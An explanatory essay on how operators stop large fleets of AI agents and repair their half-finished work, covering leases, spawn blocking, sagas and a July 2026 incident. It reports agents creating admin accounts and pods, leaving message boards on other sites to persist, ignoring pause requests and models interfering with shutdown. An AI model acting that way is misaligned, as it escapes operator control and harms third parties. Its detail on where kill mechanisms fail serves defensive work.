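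Inside a single program, a parent task usually gives each task it starts a cancellation signal derived from its own, so cancelling the parent's signal cancels all the derived ones. AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, uses Python's version of this. According to AgentScope, cancelling the task raises an error inside the agent, which ends the current step cleanly and leaves the conversation ready to resume. This is gentler than a kill, but code can catch the error and carry on, and if the program is busy with a long calculation, the error may not take effect until the calculation ends.

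Under structured concurrency, the programming language or library prevents a task from outliving the block of code that started it. The block can't finish until all its tasks have finished, and if it is cancelled, it cancels its tasks and waits for them to end. Claude Code follows a similar rule in interactive sessions, where a subagent doesn't finish until any subagents it started have finished. But the main conversation doesn't wait for subagents it starts in the background, so the rule doesn't cover them.

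### Past the edge of the machine

Cancellation inside a program doesn't reach another machine unless someone builds a way to send it there. An older version of the Helix Agents toolkit kept the handles for running agents in one process's memory, so an interrupt that arrived at a different process failed with an error. Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume* explains that version 7 writes interrupts to a shared store, so the process that receives an interrupt no longer has to be the one running the agent.

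Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a cluster of machines, keeps a record of each thing it runs. A record can include an owner reference, which names the record it depends on. When an operator deletes the owner, Kubernetes by default deletes the dependents too, which its developers call cascading deletion. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes two forms:

- In background deletion, the default, Kubernetes removes the owner at once and clears up the dependents afterwards. The owner's disappearance is therefore no evidence that the rest has gone.
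- In foreground deletion, the owner's record stays until the dependents marked as blocking have gone. But Kubernetes may overlook a dependent created while the deletion is under way, so the owner can disappear first.

An operator can also choose to delete only the owner, and Kubernetes calls the dependents left behind orphans.

Cascading deletion follows only recorded owner references. A pod that an agent creates directly, as agents did in OpenAI's research environment in July, has an owner reference only if the agent includes one. If a machine loses contact with the cluster, its containers can keep running after an operator orders their deletion. A cluster's records also don't include a virtual machine that an agent rented from another cloud.

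None of these methods works directly on an agent run by another company. The operator can ask that company to cancel the task, and can withdraw any access the agent was using. Kelly's employer sells a product that passes outside agents' tool calls through Waxell's checks, and claims that one kill signal then reaches agents inside and outside the customer's company. That is plausible for calls that go through those checks, but the signal can't end the outside agent's process or stop calls the agent makes with its own company's credentials. An operator should count such work as running until the other company confirms that it has stopped.

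### The race between spawning and killing

While an operator removes copies, the remaining ones may be starting more. Let each copy start others at an average rate *s*, and let the sweep (the program that finds and ends copies) remove each copy at an average rate *k*. If *n*₀ copies are running at the beginning, the expected number after time *t* is

*n*₀ × e^((*s* − *k*)*t*)

The number falls only if *k* is greater than *s*. If each of the 9,000 orchestrators and subagents in the example starts another copy every ten minutes on average, *s* is 0.1 per minute.

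| Sweep removes each copy after, on average | Copies after 30 minutes if spawning continues | Copies after 30 minutes if spawning is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | About 40,300 | About 2,000 |
| 10 minutes | 9,000 | About 450 |
| 5 minutes | About 450 | About 22 |

Blocking new copies helps as much as making the sweep considerably faster. A ten-minute sweep that makes no progress on its own removes 95% of the copies when new ones are blocked.

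It is harder to end copies faster than they spawn if the sweep can end only a fixed number a minute, as happens when a control plane limits how many requests it accepts. The 9,000 copies start 900 more a minute at first. A sweep that ends 1,000 a minute clears the fleet in about 23 minutes. At 800 a minute, the fleet keeps growing and reaches about 28,000 copies after half an hour. With spawning blocked, a sweep that ends 800 a minute finishes in just over 11 minutes.

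A limit on how many subagents may run at once prevents this kind of growth, but it doesn't stop an agent from replacing subagents that have been killed. By default, Claude Code refuses to start a new subagent when 20 are already running in a session. It allows more as soon as the number drops, and it doesn't limit the total over the session. If an operator kills ten of the 20 and leaves the main agent running, the main agent can start ten more.

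Working from a list causes another kind of miss. If it takes 20 seconds to list the 9,000 copies and send each a kill order, they start about 300 new ones in that time, none of them on the list. A second pass would find most of those, but the operator can avoid the chase by doing things in this order:

1. Block spawning wherever copies can start: in the harness's tool for creating subagents, the job scheduler, and the cloud account's permission to rent machines. Turn off automatic restarts and scheduled tasks as well.
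2. Freeze everything that is still running.
3. Kill the frozen tree.

Operators freeze processes before killing them because a parent may react to the loss of its children. An orchestrator may assign a lost subagent's task to another one, and a supervisor program is designed to do so. Neither can respond while frozen, so the operator can kill the processes in any order. Freezing also gives the operator time to save evidence. On one machine, `cgroup.kill` already deals with new processes, but no single command can freeze a fleet spread over many machines. Blocking spawning keeps the number of processes from growing while the operator works through the machines.

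Some harnesses let an operator block spawning without restarting anything. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* says that lowering the permitted depth removes existing subagents' tools for starting others, although the main agent can always start some. In Claude Code, an administrator can deny the tool that creates subagents. A program using Anthropic's toolkit can change permissions in a running session, but Anthropic says the change applies from the next turn, so a copy in the middle of a long turn may keep delegating until that turn ends.

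Refusing agents' requests at the model gateway also prevents them from starting new agents, as long as the refusal covers every model they can use. Claude Code, for example, can automatically switch a subagent to a fallback model that the user has listed.

### What a child should inherit

Chasing a tree of agents is much easier if each child depends on its parent from the start. One way is to extend leases, the expiring permissions to run, down the tree. The details matter, because delays can add up. Suppose each parent renews its own children's leases. A parent can renew a child's lease just before its own expires, the child can do the same for its children, and so on. With a lease of length *L* and subagents nested *d* levels deep, the last copy may keep running for

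(*d* + 1) × *L*

If the lease service checks only an agent's parent before renewing its lease, a tree with 30-second leases can take two minutes to stop with three levels of subagents, the default limit in Claude Code, and three minutes with five levels, which OpenClaw allows. If the service instead checks the orchestrator at the top of the tree before renewing any lease, the whole tree stops within about 30 seconds, however deep it is.

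To do this, the service needs a record of which tree each copy belongs to. Every child, including background jobs and rented machines, should carry its own identifier and that of the orchestrator at the top of the tree. An order to stop everything with the orchestrator's identifier can then reach all 25 members of one tree even if a subagent in the middle has already ended. An operator who has only parent-to-child links may be unable to trace what that subagent started. Kelly makes the related point that the links should be in a registry that other programs can search, not just in the orchestrator's conversation.

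A subagent's budget should also come out of its parent's. If each of the 1,000 orchestrators shares $50 with its eight subagents, the fleet can spend at most $50,000, compared with $450,000 if all 9,000 copies get their own $50. A shared budget also limits how many replacement subagents can run, because each one spends money that ending an old subagent doesn't restore.

Inherited permissions need more care because a subagent can inherit loose permissions as easily as strict ones. Codex gives a new subagent its parent's current sandbox and approval settings, even if the parent has approvals turned off. In OpenClaw, a subagent copies some of the requester's permissions and keeps that copy even if an administrator later tightens the requester's permissions. Current global restrictions still apply to the subagent, so those are the ones to change in an emergency.

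Current harnesses are weakest at handling credentials. Ideally, a child agent's credential would grant less access than its parent's, identify both agents and stop working when the parent's does. A tool gateway could enforce this by checking both credentials at every call, which would also cut off a rented machine or an outside agent that the operator can't kill. OpenClaw does not yet support fully separate credentials for each agent, because shared ones always remain available as a fallback. An operator therefore can't cut off one agent's access by removing that agent's own credentials.

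Kelly recommends letting calls in progress finish before revoking the credentials, to avoid half-completed transactions. That is sensible for an agent that has overspent its budget. If agents are breaking into another company's systems, it is better to cut their access immediately and repair the half-finished work afterwards.

Limits on depth and number keep the tree small enough to stop, and developers have chosen quite different ones:

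| Harness | Levels of subagents by default | Running at once by default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | 6 agent threads |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 subagents in a session |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 8 subagents overall, and at most 5 active children per agent |

How deeply subagents can be nested matters less than how many can run at once. Five children per agent over five levels would allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents, but OpenClaw runs at most eight at once overall, so nearly all of them would have to wait. Claude Code's limit doesn't apply at one of the highest effort settings, and Claude can exceed it by resuming finished subagents.

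Developers are still adjusting these limits. According to claudefa.st, Claude Code did not let subagents start other subagents until June 9, 2026, when Anthropic allowed five levels. By November, Anthropic had lowered the default to three and let users change it. OpenAI advises against raising Codex's limit without a specific need, because broad instructions can then lead to repeated rounds of delegation. But it has also made delegation easier to trigger. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a mode in which Codex starts subagents without the user asking, although the limits still apply.

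If subagents stop whenever their parent does, one crashed orchestrator can lose the work of eight subagents. It is reasonable to let subagents finish after an accidental failure, provided they still hold a lease that the operator can refuse to renew. Some jobs, such as a website the agent was asked to launch, should outlive the agent. The agent should hand such a job over to a named person or team, with a new credential and an expiry date. A job that nobody has taken over should end when the agent and its subagents do.

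## Unfinished actions and changes already made

Ending every agent, subagent and background job stops new work but doesn't finish or undo the work already under way. Some copies will have sent a request without receiving the reply, and others will have done part of a task that is only useful when complete. The operator then has to find out what happened and decide what to undo.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The flight reservation is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can recall the email.

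Suppose 2,000 copies are making bookings like this, and each spends 15% of its time waiting for the reply to a write (a request that changes something). Killing them all at once leaves about 300 writes whose outcome the operator doesn't know. If checking each one with the airline or hotel takes ten minutes, checking all 300 takes 50 hours of staff time.

A missing reply could mean that the request never arrived, that the hotel turned it down, or that the hotel made the reservation but the copy stopped before the answer came. Even an HTTP error, the web's standard failure code, does not by itself prove that the request had no effect, according to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026). The hotel's server may have made the reservation and then failed while replying.

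Killing a copy also leaves tasks half-finished, such as a trip with a flight booked but no hotel. If the copy had locked a shared record, other programs can't change that record until the lock expires or somebody removes it. The copy's passwords and tokens stay valid too.

### Killing, finishing the step or pausing at a safe point

An operator can kill a copy at once, let it finish its current step, or let it continue to a safe point, where it has nothing left unfinished. In the example, a copy is at a safe point when it has made the whole booking or none of it. The table is based on the assumptions that 800 of the 2,000 copies are partway through a booking at any moment, most replies take a few seconds, and a booking takes four minutes.

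| Method | Copies keep acting for | Writes with unknown outcome | Half-finished bookings | When it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill at once | About a second | About 300 | About 800 | The next action could do serious harm, or the agent may control its harness |
| Finish the current step | A few seconds in most cases | Only those that never get a reply | About 800 | The copies may be misbehaving, but each step is short and limited |
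| Pause at a safe point | Up to four minutes | Very few | Very few | The agents are behaving well and the reason for the stop lies elsewhere, such as maintenance |

Killing a copy can't stop a write it has already sent, and it loses the reply that would show whether the write succeeded. Waiting a few seconds for the 300 replies therefore avoids most of the 50 hours of checking, and no new writes start during the wait. The exception is a step that does many things, such as a script that sends 500 emails one after another, because letting it finish would send all the remaining emails.

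A safe point needs a precise definition, or a copy can delay stopping indefinitely by starting new actions. Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, groups related actions into a transaction and "seals" the group once every call in progress has returned, recorded its effect or ended in cancellation. If the agent then tries to add another action, Atomix rejects it and aborts the whole group. An operator could use the same condition to define each copy's safe point, and have the harness halt any copy that doesn't reach it within a time limit.

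The operator doesn't have to stop every copy the same way. If monitoring has identified 40 misbehaving copies, the operator can kill or freeze those and bring the others to a safe point.

A frozen copy is also useful as evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing incident reports leave out useful information, such as an agent's browser history and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). A good session log may contain much of this, but running programs and unsaved files exist only in the sandbox.

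Preserved evidence helped within hours in the July incident. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had left on another company's storage service and that OpenAI had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. Deleting the files without preserving them would have destroyed the evidence of that connection.

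A frozen copy still holds its locks and valid tokens, so the operator should revoke its access, save an image of the sandbox for the investigators and then kill it. If the operator instead resumes the copy later, its open connections may have timed out, and it could then mistake a successful reservation for a failed one and make another.

### Writing the action down first

An operator can pick out the 300 uncertain writes only if the harness recorded each action before taking it. A log of results alone would have no entry for a hotel request that was still waiting for an answer. Database engineers solved this long ago with write-ahead logging, which works like this for a booking:

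1. The harness writes to a log on another machine that it is about to reserve a particular room for a particular traveller.
2. Once the log has stored the entry, the harness sends the request to the hotel.
3. When the reply arrives, the harness adds the result to the log.

After a kill, the operator has to check only the entries without results, because an action with no entry never happened. A few of those checks will be unnecessary, because some copies will have died after writing an entry but before taking the action.

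Several agent systems now work this way. In *LogAct* (2026), an agent must store each intention in a shared log and collect enough votes before it can act. One of the voters can be a language model that checks the agent's past activity for safety problems. If the agent's machine fails, the system repairs its state from the log. This design would also give an operator another way to stop an agent, since the agent can't act on an intention without enough votes.

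*L3M* (2026) describes a harness that stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process. *L3M* claims only that this recovers "the conversation." For example, the operator can see from the log that the agent meant to book a room, but still has to ask the hotel whether the booking was made.

### Repeating a request without repeating the booking

An idempotency key is a unique identifier that the harness sends with a request. The hotel's system stores the key with the outcome. If the same key arrives again, the system returns that outcome instead of making a second reservation. After a kill, a repair program can resend the 300 uncertain requests with their original keys, taken from the log, without causing double bookings.

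Resending the request is ideal after a crash, when the operator wants the work to continue. It is less suitable after a deliberate stop, because if the original request never arrived, resending it makes a booking that the operator may not want. In that case it is better to look up the key, if the hotel allows this, and to resend only requests that the operator is willing to complete or can cancel cheaply.

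The keys also work only if the other company supports them. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* cites RIFL, which keeps durable records of completed requests inside the storage systems that use it. If an outside tool keeps no such record, saving the request locally can't make up for it. If the hotel doesn't support keys, someone has to search its reservations by name and date.

An ordinary program that restarts after a crash usually sends the same request again, but a language model may word it differently, and the harness may then give it a new key. *ACRFence* (2026) tested agents with simulated services, including a bank that rejected duplicate transfers. Agents repeated an irreversible action in all ten trials where the system restored them from a checkpoint (a saved earlier state) taken before the action, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. The trials were few, but the difference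 is too large to attribute to chance.

ACRFence therefore prevents a restored agent from repeating an irreversible action or reusing a credential it has already used up. A harness can provide much of this protection by creating the key when it logs the intention and checking a restored agent's next action against the log before allowing it.

These failures come from restoring an agent's conversation without undoing the changes it made in the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent knows, which a harness can always roll back by truncating the conversation, from what it has changed in the world, which the harness can roll back only in part. Some newer checkpoint systems restore more than the conversation. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and lets the agent keep information from earlier attempts. This can return a copy and its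 files to their state before it booked the hotel, but it does not cancel the reservation.

### Cancelling the steps that went through

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to undo tasks too long for a single database transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. They called such a task a saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a saga as a sequence of smaller transactions, each with a compensating action that can undo its effects. If something fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

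| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the flight | Cancel for a refund | For a while, nobody else could buy the seat |
| Reserve the hotel | Cancel the room | The cancellation fee |
| Reserve the car | Cancel the car | Usually nothing |
| Email the confirmation | None, only a second email with a correction | The traveller may already have acted on the first |

Suppose each copy books a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If an operator kills a copy after it has booked the hotel but before it has booked the car, a repair program cancels the hotel and then the flight. If 400 of 800 half-finished bookings include a hotel, and each hotel charges $40 to cancel, undoing them costs $16,000 in fees. Avoiding those fees is a good reason to let well-behaved copies reach a safe point before stopping them.

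Compensation can also fail, because it is a separate operation that needs its own permissions. An operator who revokes the fleet's credentials may also remove the access needed to cancel the rooms. The repair program should therefore have its own credential, preferably one that can cancel reservations but not make them.

Compensation also requires knowing what to cancel. *SagaLLM* (2025), which applies sagas to groups of planning agents, saves each step's inputs, outputs, reasoning and context so that compensation can work even when the original agent is unavailable, as it is after a kill. Asking a model to work out the repair from its conversation instead is risky if the model's behaviour was the reason for the stop.

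Undoing one agent's work can also affect another's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem when several agents' actions interleave. If one copy booked the hotel and another arranged a meeting there, cancelling the room leaves the traveller with a meeting at a hotel where they are no longer staying.

### When a paused copy wakes up

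Suppose copy A locks a traveller's itinerary, and an operator pauses A before it writes. The lock expires after five minutes so that other copies can edit the itinerary. Copy B then takes the lock and moves the trip to Thursday. An hour later the operator resumes A. Its conversation still shows that it holds the lock, so it writes Wednesday's flight over B's change. Making A check the lock before writing isn't enough, because the pause could come between the check and the write.

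A fencing token prevents this. It is a number that the lock service issues with each lock, always higher than the previous one. If A received 41, B receives 42. The itinerary database stores the highest number it has received and rejects any write with a lower one, so A's write fails once B has written. A then has to get a new lock and read the itinerary again.

An operator could use the same mechanism to enforce a stop. Each copy would carry a generation number, and the operator would raise the minimum that the database accepts. The database would then reject writes from the stopped generation, even from copies that never received the stop order. This works only with systems that check the number, and an airline's website won't. A tool gateway can check the number before forwarding a request to the airline, but it can't block requests it has already forwarded.

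As a related safeguard, Atomix numbers transactions in order and records what each agent reads and plans to change. If an earlier transaction alters something an agent has read, Atomix aborts that agent's transaction and the agent has to try again. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four simulated agents making conflicting changes to the same orders. There were about 5 conflicts per run without protection and none in 100 runs with Atomix. Locking a record only during each call made almost no difference, because the record was unlocked between an agent's read and its write.

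A copy that resumes after an hour's pause still has the old prices and seat availability in its conversation. The harness should add the length of the pause to the conversation and make the copy look everything up again before it acts.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The booking contains different kinds of actions, and an operator has to sort them before the agents start work. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, compensable if a further action can produce an acceptable result at a known cost, and irreversible if neither is possible.

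| Class | Example | Before the agent acts | After a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a draft itinerary whose earlier version the system has saved | Let it act | Restore the earlier version, unless someone has changed the draft since |
| Compensable | Reserving a hotel room | Let it act within a budget, and ask above that | Cancel the room and record the fee |
| Irreversible | Emailing the traveller | Require approval, or hold the email for a set time | Delete emails still on hold, and write to the people who received the others |

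*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a finer scale, adding a class for actions that change nothing and another for actions that are hard to recover from because the repair needs a person or an outside process. Under its suggested policy, an agent can freely take actions that change nothing. It can also take restorable actions, but must notify someone afterward. For compensable actions, it must either ask first or stay within a budget. It must always ask before taking an action that is hard to recover from, and it must never take an irreversible action on its own.

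They applied the scale to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 333 change nothing. The other 203 divide as follows:

| Class | Tools | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | 31 | 15% |
| Compensable | 18 | 9% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 19% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 57% |

By this count, a program could undo or compensate for the effects of only about a quarter of the tools that change anything. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools and agreed with the draft label for only 75. Sufi rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to undo than the draft label indicated, so the true share may be lower than a quarter.

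A tool's name is often not enough to classify it. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then tried to reopen them. Text in plain boxes was fully restored in Chromium and Firefox but lost in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Sending a file to a colleague and sending it to a stranger may also be the same tool call with a different address.

The labels that tool makers already supply are a weak substitute. The protocol lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but not as one whose action someone can compensate for. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these labels with their own for 481 tools. For 61 of them, the agent had to ask for approval under one label but not the other.

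Requiring approval for everything above the restorable class would be unmanageable in a large fleet. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded attack-free runs and found that their policy would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, 2,000 copies doing one task each would generate about 3,150 requests. Answering them at one minute each would take more than 50 hours, and the people answering would probably soon approve requests without reading them.

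A delay is therefore more practical for many irreversible actions. Suppose the fleet sends two emails a second and a queue holds each one for 15 minutes. At any moment, the queue contains 1,800 emails that an operator can delete when ordering the stop. The delay must be long enough to detect the problem, decide to stop the fleet and deliver the order. Fifteen minutes would have been far too short for the slow stop of September 20, unless the alert itself had frozen the queue.

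*CoAgent* (2026) marks tools that make payments or send external mail as unrecoverable when a developer registers them. It refuses calls to these tools until every agent earlier in the order has committed its work, rather than for a fixed time.

### What undo research has achieved

Little research on agents deals with undoing their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of them measured how well a system undoes its tools' effects after the agent's authority has lapsed. Operators face this situation when they revoke a fleet's credentials and then start repairing its work.

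Existing systems differ mainly in when they work out how to undo an action. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes GoEX, an early design from 2024 that lets a person check an action after it has happened and either undoes it or limits the damage. STRATUS keeps a stack of its executed actions and has a separate undo agent reverse them, according to *POLAR* (2026). POLAR itself searches for a way to reverse an action before it runs and blocks calls that are not reversible enough.

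CoAgent requires developers to build an undo into each tool. Each tool has one part that saves whatever the reversal will need, another that acts, and a third that reverses the action. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves the database's structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. This seems the most dependable of the four approaches, but CoAgent clears the saved material once a session commits. An operator who may discover a problem days later would have to keep the material longer, which takes up storage and means retaining copies of sensitive data.

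Atomix has the most detailed test results. It lets reversible actions go ahead, holds irreversible ones until the whole transaction is ready to commit, and compensates for completed actions in reverse order if the transaction aborts. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which something went wrong and a pending email was supposed to stay unsent.

| Method | Emails that got out, of 500 |
|---|---|
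| No protection | 500 |
| Sagas alone | 400 |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classed | 300 |

Two other methods that held emails back also let none out, but they needed more code for each tool. In 500 further trials where the email was supposed to go out, every method sent it. Relying on classes is risky because one wrong label let through 60% of the emails, as the last row of the table shows.

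In another test, the agents handled retail customers' requests while each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks with no errors, duplicates or leftovers. Restarting from a checkpoint completed 16, and the other methods completed at most 7%. Atomix helped most when a tool had acted but failed before returning its result, as happens when an operator kills a copy in the middle of a write.

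Even so, 13 of the 30 tasks did not end cleanly. The prototype runs in a single process and covers only calls that go through its adapters, so it cannot yet handle a fleet spread across many machines. Mohammadi and colleagues also point out a limit that no system of this kind can remove. If a transaction must send both an email and a payment, one may go through and the other fail, and the software can only report the partial result.

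Even a successful undo can erase changes that other people made after the agent's. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later change on behalf of someone else, and then restored the saved version. This erased the later change in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later change whenever the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In Git, which stores successive versions of code, a colleague added a commit after the agent's, and undoing "the last commit" then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

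A repair program for a large fleet should check whether anyone has changed a record since the agent did and, if so, pass that record to a person. The longer an operator waits to start repairs, the more records will need this review.

### Notes that outlast the copies

Agents working on long tasks often write plans and partial results to files because they can't keep everything in the conversation. These files are external state, like a hotel reservation an agent has made, so they can remain after every copy has been stopped. A new copy that finds them can then resume the task.

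This happened on a large scale before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, unauthorised message boards often began when one agent left a note for itself and other agents found it. The boards let agents pick up where others had left off. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in early July, it cleared the board there only as a side effect, because the leaders of the response did not yet know how significant the board was. By July 8, agents had set up another board, which responders had to find and dismantle later that month.

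Notes that agents leave on other people's websites are harder to remove. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, as a message board. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents there. The activity ended abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI had shut the agents down (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

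The wiki's moderator, who noticed the posts on June 2, did most of the cleanup, deleting pages one by one in the evenings for six weeks. Business Today (2026) puts this at tens of hours of work. The researchers were still able to rebuild the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE, and an agent that could read the history might have done the same.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that by September 10, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation. Nobody had yet linked the activity on most of the newly found sites to a particular company, so the sites' owners could read the posts but didn't know whom to ask about them.

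An operator can find such notes much faster than outsiders can if the harness or network has logged every write. The log lists the files, shared folders and websites where copies may have left something. The operator should first save the notes for investigators, in a place no agent can read. It should then block agents' access to the originals and delete them, along with cached copies and old versions. On an outside website, only the owner can clear the page history, so the operator has to send the owner a list of the pages.

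## Finding the copies that are still running

Deleting leftover notes does little good if some of the copies that wrote them are still running and can write them again. Slow copies will stop without help, so an operator should first wait out the longest expected delay after the stop order. Any copy still running after that is a survivor, and the right response depends on why it didn't stop.

### Why a copy survives

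| Cause | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The copy wasn't on the operator's list | Model requests, network traffic or costs that match no listed copy | Trace them to a machine or account, and list everything running there |
| The order couldn't reach it | No acknowledgement, and a last contact earlier than the order | Cut its network or power from outside, or wait for its lease to expire |
| An autoscaler or a retry restarted it | A start time later than the order, or an old task under a new copy's name | Turn off whatever restarts copies, then kill the copy again |
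| It received the order and didn't comply | A record that the copy read the order, followed by more tool calls | Stop it at a layer that doesn't need its cooperation |

An autoscaler is a program that keeps the number of running copies at a target. If the target is 5,000 and an operator kills 500 copies, the autoscaler starts 500 new ones. The total dips for a minute or two and then returns to 5,000, so an operator who looks only during the dip will think the stop worked.

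A job queue typically gives a task to a worker program and waits for confirmation that the task is finished. If no confirmation arrives within, say, 30 minutes, the queue retries the task by giving it to another worker. A killed copy can't confirm anything, so its task may start again up to half an hour after the operator has counted zero running copies. The operator should pause the queue and count again after the longest retry period has passed.

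A missing acknowledgement is the hardest sign to interpret, because the copy may still be running but unreachable, or it may have stopped before it could reply. The safest approach is to sort copies into confirmed stopped, confirmed running and unknown, and to treat the unknown ones as running.

### Machines that a correction could not reach

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike faced a very large number of unreachable machines. Its Falcon software runs on customers' computers and regularly downloads new rules for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released a faulty set of rules for Windows at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The rules made Windows crash. They affected 8.5 million devices, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024).

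Withdrawing the rules protected every machine that hadn't yet downloaded them. But some machines with the faulty file kept crashing before they could download the correction. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart these machines, preferably with a network cable, because a cable connects faster than Wi-Fi and made the correction more likely to arrive before the next crash. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and remove the file by hand. Machines with encrypted disks could also need a recovery key.

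CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on July 22. By July 24, the number of its Windows installations online was more than 97% of the level before the update, and by July 29 it was about 99%. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so by then nobody could tell from the total whether any machines were still broken. An operator who watches only the total number of agents running has the same problem. In a fleet whose size normally varies by 1%, 50 copies still running out of 5,000 would not stand out.

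To find individual machines, CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a search that flagged any machine that had received the file during the 78 minutes and had not been online in the past hour. Machines that never received the file were unaffected, so the search left them out even if they were offline. It would also have flagged a healthy laptop whose owner had turned it off, but it gave staff a list of machines to check.

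The same search works for agents. The operator looks for copies that were running when the order went out and have since sent neither an acknowledgement nor a final log entry. The search is more urgent than it is for crashed computers, which do nothing, because a copy that has lost contact with the operator may still be working.

The case also shows why a stop order should stay in force. After 05:27, any machine that connected got the corrected rules, even if it had been offline during the withdrawal. If an operator broadcasts a stop order only once, copies that are offline at the time will miss it.

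### OpenAI's shutdown, July 19 to 29, 2026

OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented attempt to stop a large group of agents. It took ten days, and most of the later steps dealt with something the earlier ones had not covered. The dates and times in the table are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The last column is an inference about what responders needed to know.

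| Date | Step | Records it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping active ExploitGym runs and disabling the evaluation | Running evaluations |
| July 20, first hours | They end six pods that models had created, disable 311 repositories used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts | Objects in the cluster, the package server's contents and its users |
| July 20 | OpenAI finishes blocking new ExploitGym runs | Every place that could launch the evaluation |
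| By July 23 | Staff report that all workloads using the research model's family have stopped, and OpenAI locks down the weights | Every workload and the model behind it |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the research model and the models derived from it | Which models came from which |
| July 29 | OpenAI identifies another checkpoint from the same family and shuts it down | Every saved version and the servers running it |

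An account can easily outlast the agent that made it, as happened at the start of the response. An agent created an administrator account on the package server at 16:48 on July 19, before responders began stopping runs. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after the first runs began to stop.

Staff reported on July 23 that the family had been shut down, but that report turned out to be wrong or incomplete. If every workload in the family had stopped by then, the July 25 order should have had little left to stop, although it may have been a standing ban or have covered derived models that weren't on the earlier list. The discovery on July 29 is stronger evidence, because the checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training) belonged to the same family.

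OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic" but doesn't explain how it found the checkpoint. Responders may have missed it partly because people looking for running models naturally start with the busiest, and a version that receives very few requests hardly shows up in a graph of traffic. Its name may also not have connected it with the model family, since a training run can leave many checkpoints that researchers copy and rename.

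To stop a model, the operator therefore needs both an inventory of running jobs and a register of every checkpoint, the version it came from, where its files are and which servers have loaded it. With that register, responders could have searched for servers holding any version of the research model, including those receiving no requests. The halting tool that OpenAI is building might miss a similar case unless its labels for types of agent also identify the model's family.

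On July 28, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype behind the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. It shut down the extra checkpoint a day later. The announcement may have been accurate, because it referred to one model and not the whole family, but many readers would have taken it to mean that nothing similar was still running. Such a statement is more useful if it gives the versions it covers and the time of the last check.

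### Agents that held and agents that did not

Wijk and colleagues found that throughout the July attack, agents on the improvised message board used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to manage shared work. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent asked the others to hold while it prepared its next step, and they waited for permission to continue. But another agent complained on the board that some copies "ignored our pause requests". Some agents refused to join the attack.

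The investigators found the same mixture. One agent noticed that many others were violating a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. Another announced a risky step, gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Copies that are waiting for a command to finish can miss a deadline like that, and from outside they look like copies that read the message and ignored it. To tell them apart, an operator needs a record of when each copy read the order.

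This is weak evidence about how agents respond to their operator, because the agents that waited were helping with an attack, and the ones that carried on were disregarding a peer with no authority over them. Agents also didn't always try to keep running. Wijk and colleagues describe one that had a very large budget left but agreed to end its run early because others wanted the information this would produce. In tests, however, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

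An operator who asks copies to stop should set a deadline, such as two minutes, and refuse model requests from every copy that hasn't stopped by then.

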